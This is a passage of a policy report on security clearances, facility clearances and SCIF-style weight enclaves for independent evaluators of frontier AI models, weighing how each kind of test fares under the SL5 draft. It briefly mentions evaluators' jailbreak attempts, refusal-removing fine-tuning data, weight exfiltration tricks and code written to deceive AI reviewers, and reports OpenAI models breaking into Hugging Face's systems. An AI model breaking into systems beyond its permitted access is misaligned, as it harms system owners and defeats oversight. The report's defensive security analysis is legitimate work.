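DCSA has struggled to keep up with the alerts. The number of cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Contractors complain that nobody can tell them when a case will close, and an open case can stop someone from moving to a new contract. These delays would hurt evaluators more than most contractors, since evaluators move between developers every few weeks or months. An unpaid bill sent to a debt collector by mistake could keep someone out of an entire evaluation.

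Clearance holders must also tell their security officer about foreign travel, attempts by foreigners to obtain secrets, and close personal relationships with foreign nationals. This includes close friendships with colleagues from other countries, but not ordinary contact with them. Holders must also report certain worrying behaviour by other holders, such as drug use or unexplained wealth. In an organisation of twelve people from several countries, the seven with clearances might have to report close friendships with the other five.

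One advantage of a clearance over private vetting is that other agencies can accept it. Once an agency in the Department of War has cleared someone, another part of the department can accept the decision in about two days, though transfers between departments can take weeks or months. Under the SenL ladder, by contrast, each developer would presumably vet the same evaluator separately. If every developer accepted one government clearance, METR's staff would go through the process once instead of four times.

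### Refusal and appeal

If DCSA intends to refuse a clearance to a defence contractor's employee, it sends the employee a written statement of reasons. The employee can answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, whose decision can be appealed to a board. The government needs only "substantial evidence" for its allegations, which can fall short of showing that they are more likely true than not. The employee must then show that granting the clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest.

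A case from April 2026 shows how strict this can be. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01153*, Harvey (2026) refused a clearance to the chief executive of a defence contractor who had taken cannabis to help him sleep. His state allowed it and he had a medical card. When he disclosed the habit on his form in October 2023, thirty months before the decision, he said he meant to continue but offered to stop if the clearance required it. Nobody specifically told him to stop, but a government questionnaire in February 2025 included a statement that cannabis was illegal under federal law. He carried on until September, hoping for an exception. By his hearing he had been abstinent for six months and had a clean hair test.

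Harvey treated past cannabis use as relevant but not decisive, in line with guidance from the director of national intelligence. The applicant's bigger problem was that he kept using cannabis after he had notice that it was an issue. The guidance encourages agencies to tell applicants to stop once they sign the form, so the government could have prevented some of this trouble by emailing him that instruction.

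The government has moved medical marijuana to a less restrictive legal category, but applicants and clearance holders still may not use it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The ban will remain until the adjudicative guidelines change.

Contesting a refusal takes time even when the facts are simple. The chief executive waited more than four months between the statement of reasons and the decision. In another drug case, which Borgstrom (2026) decided in March, the applicant waited seven months and also lost.

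### Why courts rarely intervene

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified.

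The Court reasoned that control over national security secrets belongs to the president as commander in chief. It also thought that a board without security expertise could not judge how much risk was acceptable when an adjudicator predicts what someone might do, possibly under pressure. It added that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that officials should err on the side of refusal if they must err.

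*Egan* concerned an administrative board, but judges have applied its reasoning to their own courts. Most have declined to hear discrimination claims that would require them to judge the merits of a clearance denial. Applicants can still sue over procedural failures, and some constitutional claims can proceed. Congress could allow fuller review, since the Supreme Court limited its ruling to cases where Congress has not provided otherwise.

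In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended *Egan*'s deference to sensitive positions without access to classified information. If an agency designated as sensitive the positions of evaluators who see private weights but no classified information, it could probably rely on that decision. But the workers in that case, an accounting technician and a manager at a military grocery store, worked for the Department of Defense. The president's authority over the government's own staff is a weaker basis for deciding who may access a private company's computers, so a court might well review a refusal to give evaluators access more closely.

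If an evaluator lost her clearance after publishing a damaging report about a model the government uses, the agency might have a good reason that it can't disclose, or it might be punishing her. A court would find it hard to tell which, because under *Egan* courts defer to agencies on clearance decisions. A developer that barred her on its own authority would get no such deference if she sued.

### What a company can't do for itself

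Much of what investigators learn comes from records that anyone could buy, such as court judgments and credit reports. But the government also has tools that companies lack, and these matter most against a foreign intelligence service. An agency can check whether the name of an applicant or a supposed former employer appears in counterintelligence files, which a company doesn't have. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from requiring polygraph tests. And lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's questionnaire may only lose a job.

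State law limits companies further. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that employers order from outside investigators. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written authorisation and offer the right to request a copy of the report.

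These protections are reasonable for ordinary jobs, where a mistake in a report could deprive someone of a livelihood, but they are awkward for counterintelligence. If an investigator suspects an applicant of links to a foreign intelligence service, a copy of the report would show the applicant, and perhaps the service, what raised the suspicion. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

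The requirements that Just Security describes apply when an outside firm does the investigating, so a company that used its own staff would avoid at least some of them. It's unclear how the law would treat a developer that orders reports on people who work for an independent evaluator, since the developer isn't hiring them. If the evaluator ordered the reports itself, the usual duties would apply, and a nonprofit with twelve employees is unlikely to have an investigator who could do the work in-house instead.

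### The offer in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to partner with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing intelligence about threats and helping to secure data centres.

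Those four words could cover anything from checking a list of names against an agency's files and telling the developer which ones raise concerns to investigating each person as if for a Top Secret clearance and judging the results under SEAD 4. The memorandum doesn't specify which. It creates no new legal powers, so agencies would need authority under existing law for whatever they do. It also refers only to companies, so it is unclear whether a developer could submit the names of visiting evaluators who work for a nonprofit.

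Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the developer only a recommendation. This would reduce the difficulty with California's law, because the developer would never hold the damaging report. But it would leave a rejected evaluator worse off than the chief executive who took cannabis, who received a statement of reasons, a hearing and a published decision. The evaluator might never learn that an agency had advised the developer to exclude them. Any vetting service for evaluators should therefore provide a statement of reasons and a way to appeal, even if some evidence has to stay secret.

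The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the terms or name the companies that have joined, so agencies could be vetting developers' staff without the public knowing.

Section 5(b) of the memorandum may be more useful to outside evaluators. It directs the government's personnel office to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government, whom agencies could call on as needed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work. The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a similar pool, whose members would get clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis. An agency would sponsor any evaluator who joined such a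 pool. The clearance would formally cover only government work, but a developer could treat it as proof of vetting.

### The British checks

In Britain, too, an individual needs a sponsor, and a government service called UK Security Vetting handles most cases. Its Security Check (SC) allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. The check covers criminal records, credit history and the files of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and most applicants never meet an investigator. Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to Top Secret material. It adds a close examination of the applicant's finances, interviews with referees and a long personal interview that can cover family, relationships, drinking and drugs.

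The division between SC and DV resembles the American one, in which Secret clearance relies mainly on records and Top Secret on interviews. British officials also typically look for five years of UK residence for SC and ten for DV, because they can't easily check time spent abroad.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has not generally required either check. In its 2025 job advertisements, it required the basic screening that all civil servants undergo, which covers identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. It strongly preferred candidates who could also pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, which includes a search of MI5's files but no credit check. Some posts required more. The government could have demanded SC from every researcher but evidently decided that many didn't need it. That may be because much testing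 relies on black-box access, in which case the decision would be a weaker precedent for people who fine-tune the weights themselves.

### The seven US citizens

Suppose an agency agrees to sponsor the example evaluator's seven US citizens for Top Secret clearances. The other five staff can't hold an ordinary clearance, whatever their records, because they aren't US citizens.

Five of the seven have nothing unusual in their own lives. They would probably pass, with an interim decision in about a month and a final one in about eight months. Their workplace might slow things down, because all five work every day with two Chinese nationals and Guideline B covers professional contacts as well as relatives. The test is whether the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure, which depends partly on whether the country is known to target Americans for secrets. An investigator would ask about this,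 but sharing an office with someone shouldn't be enough to refuse a clearance.

The cannabis user's chances depend mainly on when she stops. If she quits before signing the form, discloses everything and signs a promise to abstain, she has a reasonable chance under Guideline H. She could still be denied an interim clearance if her use was recent. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from a few years ago. If she keeps using cannabis while she waits, as the chief executive did, she will probably be denied clearance, even if her state allows it. Leaving her use off the form would be worse still, because the lie would raise concerns under Guideline E and could lead to prosecution.

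For the man with parents abroad, the country matters most. If they are retired teachers in Portugal, he should pass with little trouble. If they live in China and one of them works for a state-owned company, the government could reasonably fear that someone might threaten them to pressure him. He can't argue that the contact is casual, because few people have a casual relationship with their parents. His best argument would be strong ties to the United States, such as a spouse, children and a long career there. He might still be refused without having done anything wrong, and he would be the most likely of the seven to wait longer than the eight-month average.

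All seven would have to apply early, but the sponsor must have work that requires the clearance, and the evaluator may have no such work until a developer offers it a model. A standing contract with an agency, or membership of the reserve, could give them a reason to apply in advance. Without either, the final clearance decisions would come months after the developer had released the model the seven were supposed to test.

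## Facility clearance: when the evaluator's organisation must qualify

Even if an agency cleared all seven US citizens who work for the example evaluator, they couldn't see classified information as its employees until the government had cleared the organisation too.

### A judgement about an organisation

American contractors that handle classified information follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR Part 117. Under this rule, a facility clearance is a formal decision that an organisation is eligible, from a security standpoint, for access to classified information up to a certain level. The organisation can be a company, a university, a nonprofit or a part of one.

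A facility clearance is based on the ownership, authority and control of the organisation's key managers, according to a DCSA briefing quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on a job board's blog. The organisation needs separate permission to store classified material on its premises. Without it, a cleared organisation can still send staff to read the material at a government office or another contractor's site.

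If the same rules covered model weights, an evaluator would need a facility clearance even if it worked only on the developer's servers, but it would need storage approval only if it kept a copy of the weights on its own machines.

### From sponsor to inspection

An organisation can't apply for its own clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The organisation must need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose, although the sponsor can act while the organisation is still bidding for the work. The work can be done under a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. A need for background checks doesn't qualify an organisation, and according to Jones, DCSA drops cases where the work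 requires nothing more.

The organisation must also exist under American law, operate from the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the organisation has 20 days to submit its forms and governance documents, and 45 days for fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers. It also signs a security agreement with the Pentagon, promising to follow the rule.

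Every cleared organisation has a senior management official with final authority over its operations, a facility security officer who directs its security measures, and an official who runs its insider-threat programme. With rare exceptions, all three must be US citizens with personal clearances as high as the organisation's. One employee can hold more than one of these posts, which helps a small group.

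Other people who can influence the organisation's management, such as directors and majority shareholders, must either get clearances or be formally excluded from access to classified information, as DCSA decides. To exclude a director, the board affirms that he will have no access and that his position doesn't let him adversely affect the classified work.

The organisation must also report damaging information about its cleared staff to the government. A cleared evaluator would therefore monitor its own staff and report to officials, so the developer wouldn't need the evaluator's personnel records, which it would need under the SL5 Task Force's draft.

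DCSA inspects cleared organisations generally every 12 or 18 months, sometimes unannounced, but it is badly behind schedule. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports 4,634 inspections in fiscal year 2025, in a programme of more than 12,500 cleared facilities. In 2023 the agency estimated that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as the rules require. Its officials told GAO that for every year an inspection is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses. A small evaluator could therefore hold a clearance for years before anyone checked how it handled secrets.

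### Time taken and packages returned

DCSA doesn't publish an average time for a facility clearance. Jones quotes the agency as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." In its June 2026 strategic plan, DCSA (2026) aims to vet 90 percent of organisations within 14 days of receiving their documents and the rest within 30, and to settle any remedies for foreign influence in 45 days on average. These targets are for a computer system that the agency hopes to have fully working by the end of fiscal year 2027.

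Clearing the key managers may take much longer than the paperwork. A director who has never held a clearance must get one, which takes more than six months on average, according to ClearanceJobs figures for contractors. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance in the meantime, but under its handbook, organisations with unresolved foreign ownership are not eligible.

The official rejection figures mostly reflect problems with paperwork. DCSA's *Updated sponsorship and facility clearance package submission procedures* (2023) put the rejection rate at 53 percent for sponsors' requests and 70 percent for the clearance packages that follow. The agency wanted to cut both rates to about 15 percent and began giving applicants only one chance to correct an incomplete package (*DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures*, 2023). In December 2025 it was still returning 67 percent of the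 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year. A common mistake is to send a staff chart instead of a chart of the companies that own the applicant.

Most organisations that obtain a facility clearance keep it. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances, suspended 24 and revoked none, according to the latest figures Jones cites from the agency's budget request.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

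Officials also examine whether the organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It is if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the organisation's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the classified work. A "foreign interest" can be a government, a company or any individual who isn't a US citizen or national.

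The organisation discloses its foreign owners, directors, debts, income and agreements on Standard Form 328. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) records an industry representative's complaint that companies take months to answer the form's question about any agreements with foreign persons, because it covers so many irrelevant commercial deals.

A "yes" on the form doesn't settle the matter. Officials weigh the answers together with the foreign country's record of espionage, its security agreements with the United States, the applicant's own record of obeying the law, and the sensitivity of the information. If they conclude that the organisation is under FOCI, it can't have a clearance until it adopts a remedy they accept. For foreign ownership, the rule offers these remedies, from mildest to most severe:

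| Remedy | When it fits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat | The board names the shareholder, certifies that they will have no access to secrets, and renews the certificate every year |
| Security control agreement | A foreign shareholder is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the organisation | At least one cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the organisation or the shareholder joins the board |
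| Special security agreement | A foreign owner controls the organisation | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and other specially protected information usually requires a separate finding that it is consistent with national security |
| Proxy agreement | A foreign owner controls the organisation, and officials want it out of management | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and sit on the board; the owner keeps the financial benefit and may keep a veto over a few matters, such as a sale or bankruptcy |
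| Voting trust | The same situation as for a proxy agreement | The US citizens also take legal title to the shares |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but can't appoint a director. In that case, a board resolution may be enough. Holdings as small as 5 percent can require a remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

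All the remedies except the board resolution require a permanent security committee of the board and a technology control plan. The plan keeps foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorised to see, and can include distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas.

Foreign influence can also come through money. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) advises that a company must report a foreign contract that would bring in a substantial share of its revenue, and agree a remedy with DCSA. The company might reduce its foreign income, show that it could survive without the money, rewrite the contract or separate the team that does classified work from the rest of the organisation. A board resolution may be enough to address a foreign debt.

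The Pentagon has begun to apply similar checks outside the clearance system. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2024) requires officials to assess who ultimately owns certain contractors, and Holland & Knight (2025) explain that the aim is to catch foreign influence before the department awards a contract or research grant. This is a useful precedent for evaluators because officials can review an organisation's backers whether or not it handles secrets, though the checks still reach only organisations that want government money.

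### Universities, nonprofits and research centres

A university can hold a facility clearance without getting every trustee cleared. If DCSA agrees, the board can exclude trustees who have no part in the classified work. Universities often put secret research in a separate institute. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory at an air force base some miles from its campus, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory is a separate legal entity. A separate institute keeps guards and access controls away from ordinary teaching and makes it easier to reconcile secret work with university rules against it.

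A parent organisation must usually qualify before its subsidiary can. But under the government-wide rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, officials can exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it, as long as the subsidiary does all the classified work. A nonprofit evaluator could therefore set up a small cleared subsidiary and keep its foreign staff and public research in the parent. Officials would still consider whether the parent posed a risk.

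Federally funded research and development centres also solve the sponsorship problem. The government funds these centres under long-term agreements, and outside organisations run them. The nonprofits MITRE and RAND each run several. The Institute for Law & AI counts them among the main holders of AI security expertise outside government, alongside frontier developers, universities and small nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Because the government has a continuing need for such a centre to be cleared, the centre can apply without waiting for a developer to offer it a model. But it depends on government funding, which might make it a less convincing judge of a model the government wants to use.

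### The example evaluator's application

The example evaluator would fail before the review of its finances because it has no sponsor. The weights belong to a private company and nobody has classified them. If the developer holds a facility clearance for its own government work, it can sponsor other organisations, but only for tasks that require classified information. Testing an unclassified commercial model for dangerous abilities isn't such a task.

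An agency could create a need for facility clearance by hiring the evaluator to compare the model's answers with classified information about pathogens. It could request a limited clearance for that single contract if it explained why the need was compelling and formally accepted the risk. The clearance would cover only that agency's classified information, and the developer would have to decide whether to accept it as evidence that the evaluator could be trusted with model weights.

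Suppose a nonprofit evaluator seeking facility clearance gets 40 percent of its budget from a foreign foundation. The foundation owns no part of the evaluator, since a nonprofit has no shareholders, but it could close much of the organisation by stopping its grant. Officials would want to know whether the grant agreement gives the foundation any say over the research, and whether a government backs the foundation. If it is an independent charity in an allied country, the evaluator could probably satisfy them by removing any such say from the agreement, passing a board resolution and showing that it could survive without the grant. Its ability to survive may be hard to show, given the grant's size.

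The British director is a smaller problem if he sits on the board as an individual. The board could exclude him from classified matters, provided he doesn't run the organisation or otherwise control the work. His presence might also require a technology control plan. DCSA's predecessor, DSS, required one for any organisation with foreign directors, according to its archived page *FOCI Action Plan*. If the foundation has the right to appoint him, however, officials might treat it like a foreign shareholder with a board seat and ask for something close to a security control agreement. The evaluator, which has only twelve people, would then need a new, cleared American director and a security committee.

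None of this would reveal an American funder with an interest in the result. If a rival developer in California supplied the 40 percent instead, the evaluator could truthfully report that the money wasn't foreign, although the rival might have more use for the weights than the foundation does. A FOCI review for AI evaluators should therefore cover major funders of every nationality, especially other developers.

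### Small groups and cleared hosts

A large defence contractor already has cleared managers, a security officer, and government contracts that justify its clearance. A twelve-person evaluation group would have to take a researcher away from testing models to learn the rules and fill in the forms. The government charges nothing for processing, so the main burden is staff time, and a small group has little to spare. If access to weights required a clearance, developers and agencies might end up with the evaluators who are best at compliance rather than at uncovering models' hidden abilities.

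A small group doesn't need its own secure building to qualify. GAO reports that about 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40 percent of the total, keep no classified material on site. Their staff work at government offices or at other contractors' sites, which saves the expense of secure rooms and approved computer systems. But a group that works this way still needs its own facility clearance, which requires a sponsor, cleared managers and an answer to any questions about foreign influence.

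A second kind of hosting avoids most of that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared contractor can hire an individual as a consultant and pay them directly. The consultant needs a personal clearance, but counts as the host's employee for security purposes and normally sees classified information only on the host's premises. The seven US citizens could each become a consultant to a host, and their nonprofit might not need a clearance, though officials can decide that a self-employed consultant also needs a facility clearance.

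The choice of host would affect the evaluators' independence and their access to the weights. If the developer were the host, the evaluators would be on its payroll while they judged its model. A research centre such as one of MITRE's would be more independent, but the developer would have to send it the weights or open a connection to its own servers. An agency could also hire the seven as its own consultants, which would take them outside Part 117. In either case, officials would vet the seven people but not the organisation they return to, so they would consider the foreign grant only as far as it affected each person.

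## Accredited secure facilities and the tests that can be run in them

A cleared evaluator from a cleared organisation also needs a secure place to work. American agencies allow the most sensitive intelligence to be handled only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and the draft SL5 standard would keep the most dangerous models in rooms modelled on SCIFs. These rooms would make the weights much harder to steal, but would also slow down or prevent some of the tests that justify giving evaluators access.

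### Building a SCIF

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCIFs in directive ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The directive covers intelligence so sensitive that even people with a Top Secret clearance need further approval to see it. They may store, use or discuss it only in a SCIF that an official has accredited. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) lists the requirements a SCIF must meet, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) explains how to build one.

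The perimeter, which includes the floor, ceiling, walls, doors and windows, must be continuous. It must resist a break-in and show damage if someone cuts through it. A wall that stops at a false ceiling would fail because an intruder could climb over it.

The suggested wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, three and a half inches of sound insulation, and sealant along the top and bottom so that nobody outside can overhear conversations. If staff leave classified material out overnight and the building has no outer layer of security, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood.

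Computers and cables also give off faint radio signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes use to reconstruct the data. The government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. A specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs shielding, such as foil inside the walls.

Alarms must detect anyone who enters or tries to. Guards must respond within 15 minutes, or within five in some SCIFs. Phones and other portable devices are a risk because they can record and connect to other systems. Nobody may bring in a radio transmitter unless a specialist has judged the danger low and the accrediting official has approved it.

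The accrediting official for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) comes from an intelligence agency, approves the design before construction, and accredits the finished room. If the room can't meet a standard, someone other than that official has to approve the waiver, and other agencies no longer have to accept the room. A developer can't get its own rooms accredited for commercial work, because planning for a SCIF begins with an accrediting official's sponsorship and commercial weights aren't intelligence, but it can build them to the published specification.

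The rules for visitors are harder to apply to model evaluators, because they let someone like a plumber work without seeing what the room protects, whereas an evaluator has to use it. Builders who enter a working SCIF need a clearance or a cleared escort. In areas that store the most tightly controlled material, staff must lock away everything a visitor isn't approved to see, and a fully approved person must watch the visitor the whole time.

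### Cost and lead time

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average construction cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. A 1,000-square-foot room, which might hold the twelve evaluators in the example, would cost between $350,000 and $1 million. That expense would be minor for a frontier developer but significant for a small nonprofit. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, counts more than ten thousand secure areas across the private sector, most of them built to less strict standards than a SCIF. An evaluator could perhaps borrow one, but it would be of little use without a secure connection to enough AI chips to run a frontier model.

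The property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) gives 12 to 18 months as typical for accreditation alone. Both firms sell advice to people who need secure facilities, so they have a reason to urge an early start. But even the shortest estimate is far longer than an evaluation, so the facility has to exist before anyone knows which model evaluators will test in it.

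In January 2025 the director of national intelligence ordered that every SCIF in the country meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Stolley and colleagues expected stricter rules on radio shielding to force many owners to rebuild completely. But on 4 May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, which contractors had used to prepare for the 2028 deadline. The 2021 specification remains in force, according to Cushman & Wakefield, but a revision is coming and may apply to existing rooms. A developer building now would do well to install shielding from the start, since ODNI warns that adding it later costs significantly more.

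### From secure rooms to data centres

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705 to private data centres. Covered models and other protected company secrets replace classified information, and the top vetting tier, SenL-5, replaces a government clearance. The company's chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accrediting official.

That officer works for the company whose rooms he approves, and the draft leaves open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. He might approve a weak room to save money, or reject an evaluator's software on security grounds that nobody outside the company could check. A developer could reduce both risks by having an outside body accredit the room and hear appeals from evaluators.

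Any computer with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a shielded area built to the ICD 705 pattern. Black Zones have no such path and may be in the same building. People enter a Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following another person in. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside, as well as windows unless safety codes require them. In Red Zones, SenL-5 staff must work in pairs and escort everyone else.

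The computers in the Red Zones form an air-gapped network, with no connection to outside networks. The network can still cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, if every link between them passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Evaluators might therefore work from a Red Zone in San Francisco without travelling to the data centre, but they couldn't work from their own office.

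The weights are kept in smaller areas of the network called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site, and its racks have shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, much as RAND's quota limits each researcher. The draft lets each company choose the limit. If a thief could compress a model to 100 GB and the company wanted the theft to take ten years, the limit would be about 27 MB a day for all the enclave's users combined.

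That is a lot of text for one evaluator but little for a company running thousands of AI agents. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. An evaluator who wanted to read that reasoning would have to negotiate an exception or analyse it inside the enclave.

Most employees wouldn't notice these restrictions. Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that SL5 doesn't require a whole company to work in a SCIF, because most work at AI companies doesn't need direct read access to the full weights. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or study its internals are among those who do need such access.

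### What happens to each kind of test

Researchers who study a model's internals often work in an interactive coding environment, where they run a few lines, see the result within seconds and decide what to try next. The draft bans these environments inside Weight Enclaves, where every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. The ban is reasonable because a program with direct access to the weights could hide pieces of them in what looks like an ordinary table of results, and a reviewer can't check code in advance if the researcher is writing it as she goes.

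The draft gives no review times, so the delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Test | Can evaluators still do it? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes, from a terminal in a Red Zone | A few days at the start, while the developer screens prepared prompts; longer for prompts that look like attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, with a training program the developer has signed | Days for each new dataset or change to the code |
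| Reading activations | Yes for measurements planned in advance; open-ended exploration becomes very slow | Days for each new kind of measurement |
| Agent tasks on the internet | Only with copies of websites and online services | Weeks to build and screen the copies |

A secure facility restricts prompting less than other tests because the evaluator's own code doesn't have to access the weights. The draft's screening would flag attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but it is unclear whether it covers prompts that an evaluator types at a terminal inside the Red Zone. If it does, an evaluator who rewords a request forty times in an afternoon might have to wait for a reviewer after each attempt. The developer should exempt evaluators' typed prompts, at least when the model under attack runs separately from the company's other work.

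The rules allow fine-tuning because it is one of the tasks for which the draft created Weight Enclaves, but each revision would need a new review. If each review took two working days, ten revisions would use up the 20 business days suggested in the European Union's code. Evaluators could avoid many of these reviews by getting one flexible training program signed at the start, with settings they could change freely. They would still have to submit each new dataset for screening, and the screening system would probably flag a dataset that teaches a model to stop refusing, because it looks much like an attempt to poison the model.

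The outbound limit matters most for activations. Take a hypothetical model with 100 layers that represents each token (a word or part of one) as 16,000 numbers at every layer. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token fill

$$100 \times 16{,}000 \times 2 = 3.2\ \text{million bytes},$$

or 3.2 MB. An evaluator who had the entire daily allowance of 27 MB could export the activations for about eight tokens, which is less than this sentence. But a simple probe trained on one layer contains only about 16,000 numbers and fills 32 kB. The evaluator should therefore train the probe inside the enclave and take out only the probe and its scores.

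Even then, exploration would be slow, because each new idea needs new code. The draft also warns that someone could combine several harmless operations to extract the weights. One defence is to let the chips run operations only in an approved sequence, but researchers exploring a model can't write down the sequence beforehand. The draft lists whether such controls are feasible for fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question.

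Evaluators can do some of the trial and error elsewhere. The draft allows people to run code without a full human review outside the Weight Enclaves, where the developer may also keep lower-risk models. An evaluator could debug a program on a small model with the same design, then submit the finished version. This would catch programming mistakes, but not surprises that appear only in the large model. AI systems could also review code in minutes, but the draft predicts that attackers will write code that deceives them, and the model under test shouldn't be the reviewer.

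Air gaps most clearly limit tests of agents, because a model on an isolated network can't browse the web, rent a server or write to a stranger. Evaluators have to use imitations instead. A copied website is good enough to test whether a model can fill in a form, but it can't show how a real company's staff would respond to the model's emails. However, an air gap makes dangerous tests safer. OpenAI's models could not have broken into Hugging Face's systems from a network with no outside connection.

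If the developer has already released the model, evaluators can run internet tests on the public version, with its safeguards on. But the release weakens the case for keeping evaluators in a sealed room, because, according to Nevo, nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and prevent attackers from extracting its weights. Sealed rooms therefore offer the most protection for models that the developer keeps internal or hasn't yet released.

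### A frontier model on a classified computer

One developer has already let the government run its model inside a classified facility. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), o3 was running on Venado's own chips by 28 August 2025, so its weights must have been on the machine.

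According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Venado serves its own researchers and those at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second task is close to what the example evaluator does. The announcement doesn't mention outside evaluators or specify whether the researchers could fine-tune o3 or read its activations, so it shows only that a commercial model can run on Venado.

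The arrangement reverses the SL5 draft's plan, in which evaluators go to the developer's building. If the model runs in the evaluators' building instead, they can ask it questions based on classified research without revealing those questions to the developer, as long as the developer doesn't receive the logs. The drawback is that this requires a second copy of the weights, which thieves could also target.

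Few secure sites have the computing power to take in a model this way. Venado has 2,560 combined processor and AI chips and was the world's nineteenth-fastest supercomputer at the time. OpenAI's models have also improved a lot since o3, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would hand over its most capable unreleased model today.

The federal government is planning more such sites. In NSPM-11, the White House told officials to draw up a roadmap by 3 September 2026 that should include high-security computing facilities for advanced AI and a test range for national security uses of AI. The memorandum orders only a plan, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as "driving the buildout" of such facilities. Construction depends on money from Congress, and officials don't have to publish the roadmap.

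The sites are meant for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. An outside evaluator would probably get in only by working for one of them. If the test range goes ahead, the government could reserve some time on it for independent evaluators, giving them a secure place to work that doesn't belong to the developer.

### The example evaluator as an escorted visitor

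Suppose the developer keeps its unreleased model in a Weight Enclave and invites the example evaluator in under the SL5 draft's rules. Escorts would be the first constraint. If four of the evaluator's twelve people work eight hours a day for 20 days and two SenL-5 employees stay with them, those employees spend a total of 320 hours on the visit. The same employees look after the weights, so the developer would have a reason to keep the group small and the visit short.

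An escort lets an evaluator enter the facility but does not give them access to its computers. An evaluator whose screening wasn't finished would have to work under extra controls or tell an employee what to type. The escort rule doesn't distinguish by nationality, so the two Chinese nationals could enter on the same terms as their colleagues unless the screening or export law kept them out.

The team should do most of its programming before it arrives. It could write and debug its tools at its own office on a model whose weights are public, then send the code and training data to the developer for review. The team needs to choose which layers to probe after seeing the fine-tuning results, so its probe program should accept any layer number as a setting. Otherwise each choice of layer could require a new signature.

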